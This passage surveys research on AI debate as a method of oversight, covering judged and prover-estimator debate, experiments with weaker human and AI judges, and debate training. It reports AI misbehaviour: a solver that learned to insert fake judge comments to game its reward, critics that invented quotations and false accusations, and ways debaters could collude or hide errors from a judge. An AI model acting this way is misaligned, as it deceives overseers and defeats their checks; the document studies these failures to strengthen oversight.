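Debate also uses more computation than a single answer, so a fair test has to give both the same amount. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) did this for questions that require linking several facts, giving each system the same limit on total tokens for intermediate reasoning. In their debates, two models answered and criticized each other, then another model wrote the final answer. They also tested a system in which several models answered separately and a judge picked one answer. The table gives average accuracy for four models on two sets of questions.

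| Reasoning tokens allowed | One model | Debate | Separate answers and a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 42.0% | 41.1% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

A model can barely reason with only 100 tokens. With 500 or more, a single model scored slightly higher than debate on average. Debate scored higher than separate answers with a judge at every budget except the largest, where they tied. In one of debate's clear successes, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 47.0 percent on the harder questions with 5,000 tokens, compared with 41.9 percent alone and 45.5 percent alone with a prompt that encouraged longer reasoning.

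Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason to expect little from debate. Agents derive their messages from the material they have read, so the messages can't contain more information about the answer than the material does. An ideal reader of the material would therefore do at least as well as any reader of the messages. But real models overlook things. When the researchers replaced 70 percent of the material with random words, a team of models working in sequence overtook the single model. The argument also assumes that one model can read everything, so it doesn't apply when each agent holds evidence that the others lack.

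### Two sides before a judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed judged debate in 2018 as a way to oversee AI systems whose work is too complex for people to check in full. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that writes a large change to a computer program. A second model claims that one of the program's functions returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first model defends the function by tracing through it step by step. The second model disputes only the step that relies on a library, a collection of ready-made code. The first model cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the company uses a version that behaves differently. A human judge can settle the dispute by checking which version is installed, without understanding the rest of the program.

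In this procedure, the debaters try to narrow their dispute to one step, which the judge then decides. Pooling verdicts would mean counting the debaters' opinions of the whole program, and a premise-based vote would require the judges to decide every step. Suppose an argument has 100 steps and a judge has a 95 percent chance of being right about each one. If the errors are independent, a judge who checked every step would have only a 0.6 percent chance of being right about all of them. If the debaters narrow their dispute to one step, the judge has a 95 percent chance of deciding it correctly.

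The debaters therefore have to narrow the dispute to a step the judge can check. If a claim is false, at least one of the claims offered in support of it must be false too. The critic challenges that supporting claim, then a false claim offered in support of it, and so on until they reach a false claim the judge can check directly. If the original claim is true, its defender can support it with true claims at every stage, so any challenge ends at a true claim.

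With perfect play, debate lets a weak judge settle very hard questions. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), the 2018 result shows that a judge limited to polynomial time, which grows only moderately with the size of the question, can settle any question in PSPACE. This class contains the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long the calculation takes. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the proof gives both debaters unlimited computing power.

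### Experiments with weaker judges

In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debate helped judges answer questions about a passage they could not see. Elasky and colleagues note that the advantage shrank when judges could read the passage, so part of it probably came from debaters finding evidence for the judge. A second 2024 study, led by Zachary Kenton, tested debate on mathematics, code, logic and images, and found smaller gains over consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer without an opponent.

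Elasky and colleagues tested judges who could see all the evidence. A stronger model solved programming or logic problems, a copy of it acted as critic, and a weaker model judged whether each solution was correct. The critic could agree with the solution, so no model had to defend something it considered false. In three of five pairs of models, judges scored 7 to 16 points higher with debate than with consultancy, mainly because they accepted fewer wrong solutions. Debate made no difference in the other two pairs.

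In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often summarized the critic's opinion instead of checking it. When the judge only summarizes, the debate becomes a count of opinions. With only five pairs, it is hard to separate the effects of these two conditions from the effect of the models' general ability.

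*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI judges on little-known scientific and technological developments. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, and each judge chose between two statements before and after reading the debate. The researchers recruited the human judges so that about half began with a false belief about the general topic. They did not add such a belief to the AI judges in the table.

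| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Human participants | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The changes for the human participants, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. Consultancy did not help the human judges, whose accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. Debate did help them, but about half of that gain only brought misinformed judges back up to the 50 percent they would get by guessing. The human and AI results are hard to compare, because most of the AI judges had far fewer errors to correct at the start.

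### Training the debaters

Debate might be more useful for training a model than for judging single answers. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one model to play both solver and critic on competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker model judged each exchange eight times. The solver's reward was the share of these verdicts in its favor, and the critic's reward was the remaining share.

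For comparison, the researchers trained a solver with the same judge but no critic. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and it learned to insert comments made to look like they came from the judge or the critic. By 30 percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of its solutions contained such comments. The solver trained with a critic didn't learn to do this, and its accuracy stayed near its peak.

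Peak accuracy was 74.7 percent with the critic and 72.6 percent without one, compared with 77.3 percent for a solver trained on the correct answers. The stability is more important than the two-point gain, because an overseer who can't check the answers wouldn't know when accuracy had peaked and training should stop.

The evidence on longer debates is mixed. Elasky and colleagues found that adding rebuttals after an initial critique made no measurable difference, but they did not train their debaters. Kenton and colleagues tested rebuttals during training and found no benefit with their standard judge. When they weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning before its verdict, a rebuttal from the solver made the judge more reliable and the solver more accurate.

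### Flaws that neither side can find

The argument for judged debate assumes that the critic can find the false step. A dishonest debater can prevent this by dividing an easy question into many difficult claims. The critic may know that one of them is false but not which one. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that such arguments arose in earlier experiments without anyone planning them.

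Suppose a false conclusion rests on 100 claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither the dishonest debater nor the critic can tell which. The critic has to pick one claim to challenge, and 99 times out of 100 the judge will find that it is true.

One remedy is to make the debater write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge, but checking all of it takes more work than examining only one point. Prover-estimator debate instead removes the critic's need to find the flaw. One model, the prover, divides its claim into smaller ones, and the other, the estimator, gives a probability that each is true. The prover must then pick one of these probabilities and argue that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If the prover can't identify a mistaken probability, the estimator wins.

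In the example, the estimator can give every claim a probability of 99 percent. The prover might object that this is too low for one of them. In a simplified version of the scoring, the prover gains 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 if that claim is true and loses 0.99 if it is false. With 99 true claims and one false one, a prover that picks a claim at random gains an average of 0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0. Hiding the flaw no longer helps, because a prover that can't find it can't correct the estimator either.

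Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without needing much more computing power. They also prove that an honest prover can win, but only with a stable argument, one whose conclusion survives small changes in the probabilities of its parts. An argument that needs 100 claims to all be true is not stable. If the estimator gives each claim a probability of 99 percent and treats them as independent, the whole argument has a probability of only 37 percent, even if every claim is true. A stable argument has overlapping support, as when a program has so many tests that doubt about any one of them hardly matters.

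The method rejects a true claim if no stable argument for it exists. It therefore protects against false claims but loses some true ones, much as a committee that votes on conclusions does. The proofs also assume that people judge the smallest claims correctly, and that a suitable written proof exists for either answer, yes or no. The estimator's strategy is a response to a prover whose strategy is already fixed, so two models that learn at the same time may not reach the theorem's result. A 2026 revision of the paper corrected an error in the main theorem by changing the definition of stability.

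### Whether debaters could collude

A judge who relies on the critic to find errors can miss any that the critic withholds. To discourage this, designers use zero-sum rewards, under which one debater loses whatever the other gains. In the game that Kenton and colleagues used, the two rewards add up to 1, so no agreement between the debaters can raise both. Suppose an honest critique of a wrong solution would leave the solver with 0.3 and the critic with 0.7. If the critic instead stays silent and the judge accepts the solution, the critic gets 0.

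The rewards have this effect only if the debaters care about nothing else. If both want a dangerous program approved, the critic may accept a lower reward to achieve that. Using one model for both roles creates another possible weakness. The two rewards always add up to 1, so a model that came to value their sum would lose nothing by hiding its own mistakes. Training normally reinforces each role for its own reward, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

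Debaters who meet repeatedly could also take turns letting each other win. If they swap roles, each would average 0.5, the same as two equally skilled honest opponents, so a truce gains them nothing in a strictly zero-sum game. But if arguing reduces their reward, as a penalty for long critiques would, both do better by not arguing, and the threat of retaliation could discourage either from breaking the truce. Some formats also give the debaters a common interest. In the debates that Elasky and colleagues ran, both models can win, so if a developer trained both with rewards for convincing the judge, both would benefit from agreeing on a persuasive wrong answer.

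Kenton and colleagues ran an experiment that comes close to testing for collusion. They told the solver to give wrong answers and the critic to lead the judge to the wrong conclusion, so if both obeyed, the judge would accept wrong answers. At first the solver obeyed, and the critic often missed or conceded obvious errors. As training continued, the solver began to ignore its instruction and solve the problems, and its peak accuracy roughly matched that of debaters without such instructions. The critic kept inventing errors, and the judge became less reliable.

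This suggests that competitive rewards can overcome an instruction to cooperate in misleading the judge. It is weaker evidence about models that have learned to collude without being told to, because a model can abandon an instruction more easily than a goal it acquired in training. The researchers call the test relatively mild.

### Persuasive but wrong

Even a debater who competes sincerely may win by fooling the judge. Supporters of debate reply that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie, so a skilled opponent should protect the judge. Khan and colleagues found some support for this in 2024, when making debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy.

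Training makes this assumption less likely to hold. In early experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the critic won almost every debate by writing very long critiques, which the judge favored. Limiting critiques to 150 words solved this but left less room to explain subtle errors. When the judge was weaker, the critic still invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem.

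A critic can also be right and fail to convince the judge. The researchers gave a critic the correct answers as feedback. It learned to classify solutions accurately when rewarded for doing so itself, but improved only slowly when rewarded for persuading the judge of the correct verdict. A better critic is therefore of limited use to a judge who can't follow or won't check its arguments.

An overseer could reduce the risk by having several judges read the same debate and vote, which combines debate with verdict aggregation. In the study by Carro and colleagues, individual human judges were right 61.3 percent of the time after a debate, compared with 62.5 percent for majority votes and 65.3 percent for votes weighted by the judges' confidence. Most of the improvement over the judges' initial beliefs came from the debate. Confidence also predicted accuracy, as judgments made with at least 85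 percent confidence, about 28 percent of the total, were right 75 percent of the time.

Discussing the debate before deciding didn't help the human judges, whose accuracy went from 63.0 to 62.2 percent. For AI judges, the effect depended on the panel. Carro and colleagues prompted some judges to hold a true belief about the topic and others a false one. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0 to 44.0 percent. In panels of three copies that didn't have to agree, a judge in the minority with a true belief gave up the right answer 25.8 percent of the time, while one with a false belief switched to the right answer only 17.7 percent of the time.

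Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 percent in panels of seven judges drawn from different models. In these panels, minority judges who had the right answer gave it up 11.1 percent of the time, and those who had a wrong answer switched to the right one 27.8 percent of the time. The judges also had different personas, so the choice of models may not explain the whole difference.
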